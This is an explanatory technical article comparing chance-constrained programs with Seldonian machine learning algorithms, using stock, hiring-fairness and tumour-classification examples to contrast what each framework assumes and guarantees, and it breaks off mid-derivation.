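# Seldonian algorithms and chance-constrained programs: what each assumes and what each guarantees

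## What are a chance-constrained program and a Seldonian algorithm?

A chance-constrained program is an optimization problem in which the chosen decision may break a constraint with at most a small probability, which the planner fixes in advance. It comes from operations research in the 1950s, when planners had to schedule production without knowing future demand. A Seldonian algorithm, a concept introduced in 2017, is a machine learning algorithm with a cap on the probability that it returns a solution its user has defined as unacceptable. The goal in both is the best result subject to some requirement holding with, say, 95% probability. However, the standard chance-constrained program takes the probabilities of the uncertain quantities as known, while a Seldonian algorithm has to work from data.

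Both definitions use terms from probability and optimization. The distribution of an uncertain quantity describes which values it can take and how likely they are. An independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sample is a list of observations that come from the same distribution and don't influence one another, like repeated rolls of a die. The objective is the number to make as small (or as large) as possible, such as a cost, and the feasible set contains all solutions that satisfy the constraints. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. When minimizing a convex objective over a convex feasible set, a solution that no nearby solution improves on is the best overall, so a computer can search by repeated small improvements without getting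 stuck at a worse solution.

### The chance-constrained program

In its usual form the problem is:

minimize f(θ) over θ in Θ, subject to Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α

Here θ is the solution, Θ is the set of candidate solutions, and f is the objective. W is the uncertain parameter, whose value is unknown when the planner chooses θ. The function g(θ, W) is positive when the solution violates the requirement. The violation probability V(θ) is the true probability that g(θ, W) > 0, and the risk level α is the largest violation probability the planner will accept. The constraint is therefore V(θ) ≤ α.

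Suppose a shop must choose a stock level θ before it learns the demand W. Demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the shop accepts a 5% chance of running out, so α = 0.05. Stock costs money, so f(θ) = θ. The shop runs out when W exceeds θ, so g(θ, W) = W − θ. The program is to find the smallest stock that covers demand with probability at least 95%. A stock of 100, the mean, would run out half the time. No finite stock covers every value that a normal demand can take, and this kind of impossibility is the usual reason for a chance constraint. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes a chance constraint as a compromise with the requirement that a constraint hold for all values of the uncertain data, which can be too costly or impossible.

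The original problem was a larger version of the shop's. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) is about scheduling heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, when demand depends on the weather. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), the team first modelled the problem as a game against nature, which assumes the worst possible weather, and found that this "clairvoyant malevolence" described weather poorly. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some cold spells would have pushed demand beyond what it could supply, and the team found in the records several occasions when this had happened. They wanted a way to write down a policy that holds almost always, which a chance constraint provides.

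In *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), Charnes and Cooper presented the idea as a general tool for planning over time. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they described it as a method that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits" and looked for conditions under which the problem becomes an ordinary optimization problem with no random elements.

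Most real problems have several constraints, and there are two ways to attach probabilities to them. Individual chance constraints give each condition its own probability. A joint chance constraint requires all the conditions to hold at once with a single probability, which is stricter at the same probability level. Suppose the shop sells two products and covers the demand for each with probability 95%. If the demands are independent, it covers both with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so a joint constraint at 95% would rule that plan out. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, analyzed the joint case for linear constraints. They found that for many common distributions the constraint lacks the shape that solvers need, but that taking logarithms fixes this in an important class of problems. András Prékopa took up the subject in 1970 and,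 according to Nemirovski and Shapiro, went on to show that the feasible set of some chance constraints is convex for a wide family of distributions, including the normal.

A joint constraint can be written as a single one by letting g be the largest of the separate functions g₁, …, gₖ, because the largest is at most zero exactly when all of them are. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) takes this approach. Nemirovski and Shapiro caution that it can destroy a simple structure in the original constraints, which may make the problem harder to solve.

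They also note that the planner needs the distribution of W to write the program down, before any computing, and that finding it "in practice is not always easy". The shop knows this distribution only because the example supplies it.

### The Seldonian optimization problem

Machine learning usually starts without that knowledge. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a 2017 preprint by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, introduced the Seldonian framework, and a revised version appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The framework was motivated by users who can clearly describe what an algorithm must not do but have no practical way to prevent it.

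The supplement to the 2019 paper makes the case with a hiring example. Job applicants fall into two equally large groups, A and B. Aptitude Y is normal with variance 1 in both, around +1 in group A and around −1 in group B. An applicant's résumé score X equals Y plus standard normal noise (mean 0, variance 1). A company has records of past applicants and wants a line, θ₁x + θ₂, that predicts aptitude from the score. It will not know which group a new applicant belongs to. It also wants a line that does not favour either group, and it measures favour by the discrimination statistic:

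d(θ) = E[θ₁X + θ₂ − Y | A] − E[θ₁X + θ₂ − Y | B]

E stands for expected value, the average over the whole distribution. The first term is the average amount by which the line over-predicts for group A, and the second is the corresponding average for group B. So d measures how much more the line over-predicts for one group than for the other. If one group's members really do have higher aptitude, they can receive higher predictions without changing d. The company requires |d(θ)| to be at most 0.1.

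Ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest mean squared error, misses this by a wide margin. Thomas and colleagues fitted it to 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 applicants each, and d averaged −0.67. More data would not help. With an unlimited supply the fitted line is 2x/3, and its d is −0.67 too. The arithmetic is short: the average member of group A has a score of 1 and an aptitude of 1, and the line predicts 0.67. The average member of group B has a score and an aptitude of −1, and the line predicts −0.67. So group A comes out a third of a point too low and group B a third too high. Because the score is noisy, the line with the least squared error pulls predictions towards the middle, and the group above the middle pays for it. (The supplement also describes 2x/3 as the best prediction of any shape at every score. That is a slip, since the exact conditional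 mean is the curve x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), but a harmless one: the curve's d is about −0.65.)

Nothing in this set-up would alert the user, because the groups are the same size, the records are accurate, and the algorithm doesn't use group membership when it predicts. The effect also appears in real data. The team predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods over-predicted for men and under-predicted for women, with a gap of roughly 0.3 grade points on a 4-point scale, according to the project's overview page, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*.

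Once the user has noticed the problem, the standard approach lets them change either the objective or the feasible set. To change the objective, they add a penalty of λ times |d(θ)| to the squared error, which requires choosing λ. In the hiring example, Thomas and colleagues found that a λ of about 4.9 brings the average d within 0.1 of zero, but they could find that value only by simulating many training sets from a distribution that a real user does not have. To change the feasible set, the user allows only lines in the safe set S, those with |d(θ)| ≤ 0.1, but identifying those lines also requires the distribution of applicants. Thomas and colleagues treat chance constraints as a way to restrict the feasible set and object to them on the same ground. They state this objection with little qualification in the main text. In the supplement, they grant that several variants of chance-constrained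 programming require less information, but argue that none they knew of could handle the hiring example.

Their own proposal moves the constraint from the solution to the algorithm:

maximize f(a) over algorithms a in 𝒜, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i = 1, …, n

D is the whole training data set, here the records of all the past applicants. It is treated as random because a different draw of applicants would have produced different records. An algorithm a is a function that takes a data set and returns a solution, so a(D) is the fitted line. 𝒜 is the set of algorithms under consideration, and f scores an algorithm, for instance by how small its average squared error is. Each constraint function gᵢ measures one kind of undesirable behaviour and depends only on the solution. The hiring example has one constraint function, g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1, and a line is acceptable when g(θ)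 ≤ 0. The confidence parameter δᵢ is the largest allowed probability, over draws of the training data, that the algorithm returns a solution θ with gᵢ(θ) > 0.

Each of these constraints has its own probability, as individual chance constraints do. A user who needs two of them to hold jointly can combine them into a single g.

This formula states a goal for the person who designs the algorithm. The user's part comes later and is smaller: choose g and δ. The user need not know the value of g for any particular line, and in the hiring example could not know it, since d is an average over a distribution that the user has never seen. (How the algorithm makes up for that is mostly a matter of testing a candidate on data held back for the purpose.)

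Finding the best algorithm in this sense is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call any algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the probability constraints, regardless of its score on f. An algorithm is quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as exact normality of a mean. They also let an algorithm return No Solution Found (NSF) when the data do not support returning any solution, and they count that output as acceptable by definition. An algorithm that always returns NSF is therefore Seldonian but useless, and the objective f is meant to give it a low score.

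Optimizing over functions of the data has a precedent in chance-constrained programming. In the general problem that Charnes and colleagues stated in 1972, the planner selects a decision rule, which may respond to random quantities as they become known. A fixed decision, like the shop's stock level, is the simplest kind of rule. An algorithm that turns data into a line is a rule in much the same sense. But the planner in the 1972 problem knows the joint distribution of the random quantities and can use it to work out which rules are feasible, whereas the designer of a Seldonian algorithm has to produce a rule that works without knowing the distribution.

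The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In a 2019 UMass Amherst press release, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Philip Thomas explains that Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require certainty that no human will come to harm, which leaves the robots unable to act, and that Seldon's remedy is to reason about safety in probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces the framework to 2015 work by Thomas and co-authors on improving a policy (a rule for making a sequence of decisions) with high confidence that the new one is no worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the formulation to language models, with the expected harmfulness of a model's responses as g.

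### Notation

Papers in these literatures use the same Greek letters for different quantities, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. The supplement by Thomas and colleagues uses δ in both formulations, first for the risk that a fixed solution fails and a few pages later for the probability of drawing training data that lead to an unacceptable solution. Nemirovski and Shapiro use α for the first and δ for the second. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* uses ε for the risk, while Thomas and colleagues use ε for the limit on |d(θ)|. In the 1972 paper by Charnes and colleagues, α is the required probability of success, so their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 elsewhere. *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models* (2025) also requires success with probability at least α, but labels α the acceptable violation probability.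 Following that label and entering 0.05 would produce a constraint that needs to hold with a probability of only 0.05.

From here on, α is the largest allowed probability that a fixed solution breaks its condition on W, and δ is the largest allowed probability, over draws of the training data, that an algorithm returns an unacceptable solution. The stock example has an α of 0.05 but no δ, because it involves no training data. The hiring example has a δ but no α. Its 0.1 is not a probability; it limits the size of an average error, measured in points of aptitude.

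## What is the probability about in each guarantee?

A chance constraint and a Seldonian constraint both require an acceptable result with probability at least 1 minus some small number. In a chance constraint, that probability is over the random quantity W, with the solution held fixed. In a Seldonian constraint, it is over the training data, and the solution varies too because the algorithm computes it from the data.

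The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues calls this "the key distinction". It contrasts the probability that a solution will cause undesirable behaviour with the probability that an algorithm will produce a solution that is likely to do so. (The discussion of chance constraints in the 2019 supplement leaves this passage out, though the supplement's later sections rely on the same idea.)

### Solutions and algorithms

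In the stock example, a stock of 120 runs out with a probability of about 16%, and a stock of 140 with a probability of about 2%. These probabilities depend only on the stock level and the distribution of demand, so they would be the same if the shop had never kept a sales record. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that will control a robot tomorrow, where W is the world the robot will encounter. Perhaps no network is certain never to harm anyone, but each has a definite probability of doing so, whether or not anyone can calculate it. A chance constraint sorts the networks by that probability, so Thomas and colleagues describe it as a language for specifying the safe set S.

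The hiring example also has a safe set S. A line with slope θ₁ and intercept θ₂ over-predicts by θ₁ + θ₂ − 1 on average for group A and by −θ₁ + θ₂ + 1 for group B. The difference is d(θ) = 2θ₁ − 2, so S contains every line with a slope between 0.95 and 1.05, whatever its intercept. Whether a line is in S does not depend on the training set. For example, a line with slope 0.97 is always in S, and a line with slope 0.90 never is.

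The line the company gets depends on its training set, and the probability in the Seldonian constraint is over the random draw of that set. Thomas and colleagues explain that if someone drew many complete training sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most roughly 100δ% of the resulting models would be unacceptable. Suppose 10,000 companies each have records of 1,000 of their own past applicants, all drawn from the same distribution, and all use the same Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05. At most about 500 of them should get a line with a slope outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05. The rest get an acceptable line or No Solution Found.

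Ordinary least squares does about as badly as an algorithm can by this standard. Across training sets of this size, its slope averages 0.67 with a standard deviation of only about 0.015, so practically none of the 10,000 companies would get an acceptable line.

### Two formulations that fail

Thomas and colleagues constrain the algorithm, although the user cares about the model it produces. They consider two more direct formulations and reject both.

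The first is to maximize f(θ) subject to Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ. Nothing inside this probability is random. The line with slope 0.97 is in S, so its probability of being in S is 1, while the line with slope 0.90 is outside S and has probability 0. For any δ below 1, the constraint therefore only requires θ to be in S, and the user doesn't know S.

The second formulation replaces the probability with a degree of belief, B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ, where B measures how strongly the data D support the view that θ is acceptable. The 2017 preprint suggests two versions of B based on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis. Taken literally, neither is much use, because any exact list of 1,000 applicants is extremely improbable under every hypothesis. Requiring a likelihood of at least 95% would reject nearly every solution, and requiring the same of one minus the likelihood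 of the opposite hypothesis would accept nearly every solution. In the more useful version, a solution passes if a statistical test shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that it is acceptable. The test uses an inequality that limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average.

Thomas and colleagues object to this formulation for two reasons. The first is that the set of solutions that pass is random, because it depends on the data, whereas the designer's goals are not. This is more a complaint about tidiness than a reason to expect harm. The second, much stronger objection is that the formulation can return an unacceptable solution with high probability, even though every individual test is sound.

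Suppose there are 100 candidate models and, unknown to the user, all of them are unacceptable. Each gets its own independent test with δ = 0.05, so each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one passes with probability 99.4%. The optimizer considers only models that have passed, so it will then return an unacceptable one. The 5% limit on wrongly passing holds for each model on the list but not for the model the optimizer returns, because that model was chosen from those that passed.

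By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of |Θ| solutions passes wrongly with probability at most δ, the probability of returning an unacceptable one can therefore be as large as min{1, δ|Θ|}. Independent tests give a lower probability. With 20 unacceptable solutions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, but independent tests give 64%. The worst case occurs when no training set causes more than one unacceptable solution to pass.

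Overlap between the tests has the opposite effect, and the hiring example is a mild case. The bound is useless there because there are infinitely many lines. But suppose the algorithm tests every line on the same 1,000 applicants, once against d being below −0.1 and once against d being above 0.1, and allows each test an error probability of δ/2. The estimate of d rises steadily with the slope, so a line with a slope below 0.95 can pass the first test only if the borderline slope of 0.95 also passes, which happens with probability at most δ/2. The same goes for slopes above 1.05 and the second test. The chance that any unacceptable line passes both tests is therefore at most about δ, however many lines there are. This argument requires a single slope. With nine exam scores, as in the Brazilian student data, the candidates don't fall into one order, and an optimizer has many more ways to exploit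 chance patterns in a sample.

Two other papers describe the same problem. *Conformal Policy Control* considers an agent that estimates the risk of many candidate policies and deploys the most ambitious one that still looks safe. It warns that this choice favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem for ordinary model fitting. For a model fixed in advance, the average error on a sample approaches the true average error as the sample grows. But any given sample may be misleading about some models, and a procedure that uses the sample to choose a model may choose one of those.

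One remedy is a bound that covers all the candidates at once. With 100 candidates, testing each at δ = 0.0005 brings the total back to 5%, but makes each test much stricter. Another is to test only the chosen candidate, using data that was not used to choose it. Most Seldonian algorithms do this.

The selection argument does not apply if B is a Bayesian posterior probability, which the user gets by assigning prior probabilities to the possible distributions of applicants and updating them on the data. If the algorithm returns only lines whose posterior probability of being acceptable is at least 95%, that minimum holds for every data set, however the algorithm chooses among those lines. Averaged over the prior and the data, the returned line is then acceptable at least 95% of the time. But this average covers all the distributions in the prior, while a Seldonian constraint has to hold for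 the one that the data come from. For that distribution, the algorithm might fail much more often.

### One guarantee inside the other

The two kinds of probability can appear in a single guarantee. A constraint function g may measure anything about a solution, including its violation probability. Setting g(θ) = V(θ) − α turns the Seldonian constraint into:

Pr over D of [V(a(D)) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner condition is a chance constraint on the solution the algorithm returns, and the outer probability is over training sets. Scenario programs, which enforce a constraint on sampled values of W, also have this kind of nested guarantee.

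Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. The user counts the network as acceptable if its probability of calling a malignant tumour benign (a false negative) is at most 0.1%. (The supplement's next sentence has "false positives", evidently a slip.) Here W is a malignant tumour drawn at random and α = 0.001. If the user also chooses δ = 0.05, then out of 1,000 training sets, about 950 or more lead either to a network that misses at most one malignant tumour in a thousand or to No Solution Found. The guarantee doesn't limit the false negative rate of networks trained on the other 50 or so.

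Those remaining cases matter when calculating a single overall probability. Suppose a hospital has not yet collected its training data, and a patient with a malignant tumour will arrive after the network is in use. The probability that the network misses the tumour could be as high as 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, nearly all of which comes from δ. A very small α therefore does not ensure a low overall risk unless δ is also small, or there is some other reason to think that the bad networks' miss rates are not far above α.

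*Conformal Policy Control* instead offers the overall kind of guarantee, which limits the expected loss averaged over both the calibration data and what happens next. This is not interchangeable with a nested guarantee, because an expected miss rate of 5% could mean that half of all training sets give a miss rate of 10% and the other half give zero. A limit on the expected rate can be turned into a nested guarantee with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds α with probability at most its mean divided by α. But reaching α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 this way requires an expected miss rate of at most 0.00005, or one tumour in 20,000.

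Some Seldonian constraints don't have this inner layer. The hiring constraint, for example, has no α. A nested guarantee needs no data if the distribution of W is known, because the planner can then find a θ with V(θ) ≤ α and use an algorithm that ignores its input and always returns that θ. This algorithm satisfies the Seldonian constraint even with δ = 0. In this sense, the standard chance-constrained program is a special case of the Seldonian problem that considers only constant algorithms.

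### A Seldonian problem as a chance-constrained program

The Seldonian constraint Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ also has exactly the form of a chance constraint if we treat the algorithm a, rather than the line, as the decision and the whole training set D as the uncertain parameter.

| Part of the program | The shop | The hiring problem, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Stock level θ | Algorithm a |
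| Uncertain parameter | Demand W | Records of all past applicants, D |
| Condition | Stock covers demand | d(a(D)) lies between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Allowed probability of failure | α | δ |
| Distribution of the uncertain parameter | Known | Unknown |

This extends the older framework only slightly, because its general form already lets the planner choose a decision rule instead of a fixed decision. Charnes and Cooper wrote of "stochastic decision rules" in 1959, and Charnes and colleagues later allowed linear rules and much more general ones. They treated any coin toss within a rule as one more random variable, drawn beforehand. Thomas and colleagues handle randomness in the same way, by counting the random numbers an algorithm uses as part of the data set.

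In their usual forms, chance constraints restrict solutions, while Seldonian constraints restrict algorithms. But the general form of chance-constrained programming can express both kinds of constraint, so the logical form of the constraint can't be the whole difference between the two frameworks.

The two problems still differ in what the planner knows, and the difference goes further than the last row of the table. The shop doesn't know tomorrow's demand, but it can work out in advance whether a given stock would meet any particular demand, and at the end of the day it can see whether the stock was enough. The company can't compute whether g(a(D)) ≤ 0 even after it has fitted the line to the training set, because it still doesn't know the distribution of applicants. In the rewritten program, both the probabilities and the condition itself therefore depend on the unknown distribution, and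 the designer has to find an algorithm that meets the constraint whatever that distribution is.

Rewriting the problem this way also doesn't show how to solve it. A solver for chance-constrained programs typically searches over a list of numbers, with a convex objective and known probabilities. Here it would have to search over functions that take entire data sets as input. Rules were hard to optimize even in the older setting, where the joint distribution is known. Charnes and colleagues considered a general two-stage problem, in which the planner makes some decisions now and others after seeing part of the random vector. They reported that they could prove a piecewise linear rule is optimal for the second stage but had no algorithm for finding it.

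### Comparison with PAC learning

Machine learning had guarantees over random training sets long before 2017. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, concerns whether an algorithm can come close to the best model in a given class, whatever the distribution of the data. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) uses a version in which a class is PAC learnable if, for every tolerance ε and every δ, some finite number of samples is enough to obtain, with probability 1 − δ, a model whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

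Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantees as similar in spirit to PAC guarantees, and δ means the same thing in both. However, a PAC guarantee compares the model's loss with the best achievable loss, so it doesn't ensure that the model meets a separate requirement. In the hiring example, as the number of applicants grows, the mean squared error of least squares gets arbitrarily close to that of the best line, 2x/3. That line is well outside the safe set, so the probability that least squares returns an acceptable line approaches 0, even though the probability that it returns a nearly optimal one approaches 1.

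Chamon and Ribeiro extend the definition to cover constraints. A probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learner must, with probability 1 − δ, return a model that is within ε of the best loss among models that meet the constraints, and that approximately meets the constraints itself. If a constraint limits an average, the average may exceed the limit by up to ε. If a constraint applies to every individual case, the model may break it on cases with a total probability of at most ε. This second version is the nested guarantee with ε in place of α.

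Chamon and Ribeiro prove that, when the losses are bounded, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable, and that the number of samples needed grows in the same way, as (d + log(1/δ))/ε². (Here d measures how flexible the class of models is and is not the discrimination statistic.) Halving the error tolerance ε therefore quadruples the data required, while halving the failure probability δ adds only a little. Boero and colleagues show that the result depends on how PACC learning is defined. Their definition requires the model's loss to be close to the constrained optimum, whether above or below it, whereas Chamon and Ribeiro only limit how far above it the loss may lie. Boero and colleagues give an example with constraints on every individual case in which PACC learning in their stricter sense is impossible, even though sample averages are reliable for all models at once, the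 usual sufficient condition for PAC learning.

Unlike a PACC guarantee, a Seldonian guarantee allows no slack, so a line with |d| = 0.11 is unacceptable, even though a PACC learner with ε = 0.02 could return it. The Seldonian guarantee also holds for any amount of data, whereas a PACC guarantee starts only at the required number of samples. But the Seldonian guarantee does not cover accuracy, so an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found meets it, even though that algorithm could never be a PACC learner.

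A designer can in principle build a Seldonian algorithm from a PACC learner. The designer tightens the limit on |d| from 0.1 to 0.1 − ε, so that the limit is still at most 0.1 after adding the slack, and returns No Solution Found whenever there are fewer samples than the theorem requires. But the designer needs to know the required number, and the theorem gives it only up to an unspecified constant.

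### What the guarantees leave out

When a company runs a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 and receives a line, the 95% describes the procedure over all the training sets it might have received. It isn't the probability that this particular line is acceptable, since the line is either in S or not. The share of returned lines that are unacceptable can be much higher than 5%, because No Solution Found counts as acceptable. Suppose that, over 10,000 training sets, an algorithm returns No Solution Found 9,000 times, an acceptable line 500 times and an unacceptable line 500 times. It satisfies the constraint because it returns an unacceptable line for only 5% of training sets, but half of the lines it returns are unacceptable. The constraint allows this extreme case, though a well-designed algorithm might do far better.

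A chance constraint also doesn't give the probability that a particular solution satisfies it, given the data. When the distribution is known, the planner can work out whether the solution satisfies the constraint without relying on data. When the distribution is unknown, the constraint only sets the requirement, and the user would need a prior to calculate the probability that the solution meets it.

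Both guarantees also cover only what someone has written into g. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. In the stock example, the constraint limits how often the shop runs out, so a shortage of one unit counts the same as a shortage of 50. In the hiring example, the constraint limits an average. The line with slope 1 and intercept 0 has d = 0, yet its prediction is off by more than one point of aptitude for about 32% of applicants in each group. Boero and colleagues object to constraints on averages in general, because a model can satisfy them while systematically failing for some kinds of input.

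Adding more constraints doesn't always help, because some conflict. A different user might object to a large gap between the groups' average predictions as well as between their average errors. In the hiring example, the gap in predictions is 2θ₁, so every line that satisfies the original constraint has a prediction gap of at least 1.9. If the user requires both gaps to be small, no line qualifies, and Thomas and colleagues note that a Seldonian algorithm should then return No Solution Found with high probability. If the user leaves out the second requirement, the algorithm can return a line with a prediction gap of 1.9 or more and still meet its guarantee.

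The same limit applies when g relies on a learned measure of harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* constrains the average score that a cost model gives to a language model's responses. The cost model is trained on human judgements about which of two responses is more harmful. The guarantee is about that score, so it doesn't cover a kind of harm that the judges overlooked or that the cost model fails to detect.

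## What does a chance-constrained program do with a known distribution, and what if the distribution is only estimated?

A planner who knows the distribution of W can often turn a chance constraint into a deterministic constraint on θ and then solve the program without data.

### The normal case

Suppose a workshop makes several products. The vector θ lists how many units of each it will make, W lists the uncertain hours of work each product takes per unit, and b is the hours available. The total workload is Wᵀθ, the sum of each entry of W times the matching entry of θ. The workshop wants Pr(Wᵀθ ≤ b) ≥ 1 − α.

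Let W be normal with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much the entries vary and how far they vary together. The workload is then a single normal number with mean μᵀθ and standard deviation √(θᵀΣθ), so

Pr(Wᵀθ ≤ b) = Φ((b − μᵀθ) / √(θᵀΣθ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. This is at least 1 − α exactly when the fraction is at least z, the number for which Φ(z) = 1 − α. For α = 0.05, z is about 1.645. Multiplying out gives

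μᵀθ + z√(θᵀΣθ) ≤ b

The average workload plus a safety margin has to fit into the available hours. The square root is a convex function of θ, so the feasible set is convex as long as z isn't negative, which holds for any α up to one half. Constraints of this shape are called second-order cone constraints, and standard solvers handle them quickly and reliably.

In the stock example, the formula gives 100 + 1.645 × 20, or about 132.9 units. Other distributions are also easy to handle when there is a single constraint and the random quantity stands alone on one side, because the planner can replace that quantity with its (1 − α) quantile, as Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022) note in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*. If demand were 80 plus an exponential variable with mean 20, it would still have mean 100 and standard deviation 20, but its upper tail would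 be longer, and the planner would need to stock its 95th percentile, 139.9 units.

The planner also needs to know how the random quantities vary together. Suppose two branches of the shop, each with the original normal demand, share a warehouse. If their demands are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 28.3 and the warehouse needs about 246.5 units. If the two demands always rise and fall together, it needs 265.8.

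### The hiring example with full knowledge

Full knowledge also solves the hiring example, which has no α. An acceptable line needs a slope θ₁ between 0.95 and 1.05, as the previous section showed, so what remains is to find the one with the smallest mean squared error. The résumé score X is the aptitude Y plus noise N, so the prediction error θ₁X + θ₂ − Y equals (θ₁ − 1)Y + θ₁N + θ₂. Over both groups together, Y has mean 0 and mean square 2, and N has mean 0 and variance 1. Therefore

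mean squared error = 2(1 − θ₁)² + θ₁² + θ₂²

The best intercept is 0. Without the constraint, the best line is the least-squares line, which has a slope of 2/3 and a squared error of 0.67. The error grows as the slope moves away from 2/3, so the best acceptable line has the nearest permitted slope, 0.95, and an error of about 0.91. The fairness requirement raises the squared error by about a third. The company can't do this calculation because it doesn't know the distribution.

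Both solutions lie on the boundary of the constraint. A stock of 132.9 runs out with probability exactly 5%, and the line with slope 0.95 has d = −0.1. This is typical, because the objective usually conflicts with the constraint, and it does no harm as long as the distribution is right.

### Why a known distribution may not be enough

A solver can handle a chance constraint efficiently only if the feasible set is convex and the violation probability V(θ) can be computed quickly. Nemirovski and Shapiro call this combination a "rare commodity".

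Prékopa showed that if W has a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave, and the pairs (θ, W) that meet the requirement form a convex set, then the solutions θ that meet it with probability at least 1 − α also form a convex set. Log-concave distributions include the normal, the exponential and the uniform distribution on any convex set. The result covers a shop with several products, where each demand stands alone on one side of its inequality, but not the workshop, where W multiplies θ. For that case, Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result by Lagoa, Li and Sznaier, which gives convexity for a single linear constraint if the density is log-concave and symmetric and α is below one half.

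Other distributions can make even a tiny problem nonconvex. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give an example with two decisions, x₁ and x₂, and two requirements, 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ ω₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ ω₂, which must hold together with probability at least 60%. The pair (ω₁, ω₂) takes nine possible values with known probabilities. Adding up those probabilities shows that the plan (0.55, 0.35) meets both requirements with probability 66% and the plan (0.50, 0.50) with probability 70%, but the plan halfway between them with probability only 46%. A solver that moves in small steps straight from one good plan towards the other would therefore pass through plans that miss the 60% requirement.

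In that example, the probabilities are easy to compute, but the search is hard. The planner has to choose which possible values the plan won't cover, and the number of combinations grows rapidly as the list of values gets longer. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report a proof by Luedtke and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard once there is more than one requirement, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

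The opposite difficulty arises when the workshop's hours per unit are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that W is uniform on a box. The feasible set is convex for α below one half, but V(θ) is now the volume of the part of a high-dimensional cube beyond a flat cut. Khachiyan proved that computing such volumes is hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the number of products and the number of digits wanted.

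Simulation estimates the probability of a violation by drawing many values of W and counting the violations. Estimating a small probability α to within about 10% of its value takes around 100/α draws, or ten million for every candidate solution when α = 0.00001. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, concludes that the normal distribution is essentially the only general case that avoids both difficulties.

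### Safe convex approximations

The usual response is to replace the chance constraint with a stricter one that a solver can handle. Every solution that satisfies the stricter constraint also satisfies the original, but the solver may miss better solutions that the original allows.

The simplest way to handle a joint constraint with m requirements is to split the risk equally. By Boole's inequality, all the requirements hold together with probability at least 1 − α if each fails with probability at most α/m. Suppose the shop sells two products with independent normal demands and wants to cover both with probability 95%. Splitting the risk means covering each with probability 97.5%, which takes 139.2 units of each, only 0.1 more than the exact answer of 139.1. If the two demands were always equal, 132.9 units of each would be enough, so splitting the risk would overstock each product by 6.3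 units. An unequal split might do better, but Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that letting the solver choose the split makes their approximation nonconvex.

A single requirement may still be intractable. V(θ) is the expected value of a step function, equal to 1 when g(θ, W) > 0 and 0 otherwise, and the step is what spoils convexity. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex curve that never lies below it. For any t > 0, the ramp max(0, 1 + g/t) is such a curve, so

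V(θ) ≤ E[max(0, 1 + g(θ, W)/t)]

If the right-hand side is at most α for some t, the chance constraint holds. They show that the ramp gives the least conservative approximation among the curves their method allows.

The resulting condition requires the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of g to be at most zero. For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of g over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the stock example, the shop must hold enough to cover the average demand on the busiest 5% of days, about 141.3 units. Unlike the original constraint, this condition accounts for the size of a shortage. But the expected value on the right-hand side can be hard to compute, even when W has independent components with simple distributions.

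The Bernstein approximation uses the curve exp(g/t) instead. It is looser but easier to compute under three conditions:

- The components W₁, …, W_d are independent.
- Each has a known moment generating function, M_j(s) = E[exp(sW_j)], that is finite and easy to compute.
- The requirement has the form g₀(θ) + ΣW_j g_j(θ) ≤ 0, where the functions g_j are convex, and are linear (apart from a constant) for any W_j that can be negative.

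Independence turns the expected value of the exponential into a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The constraint becomes

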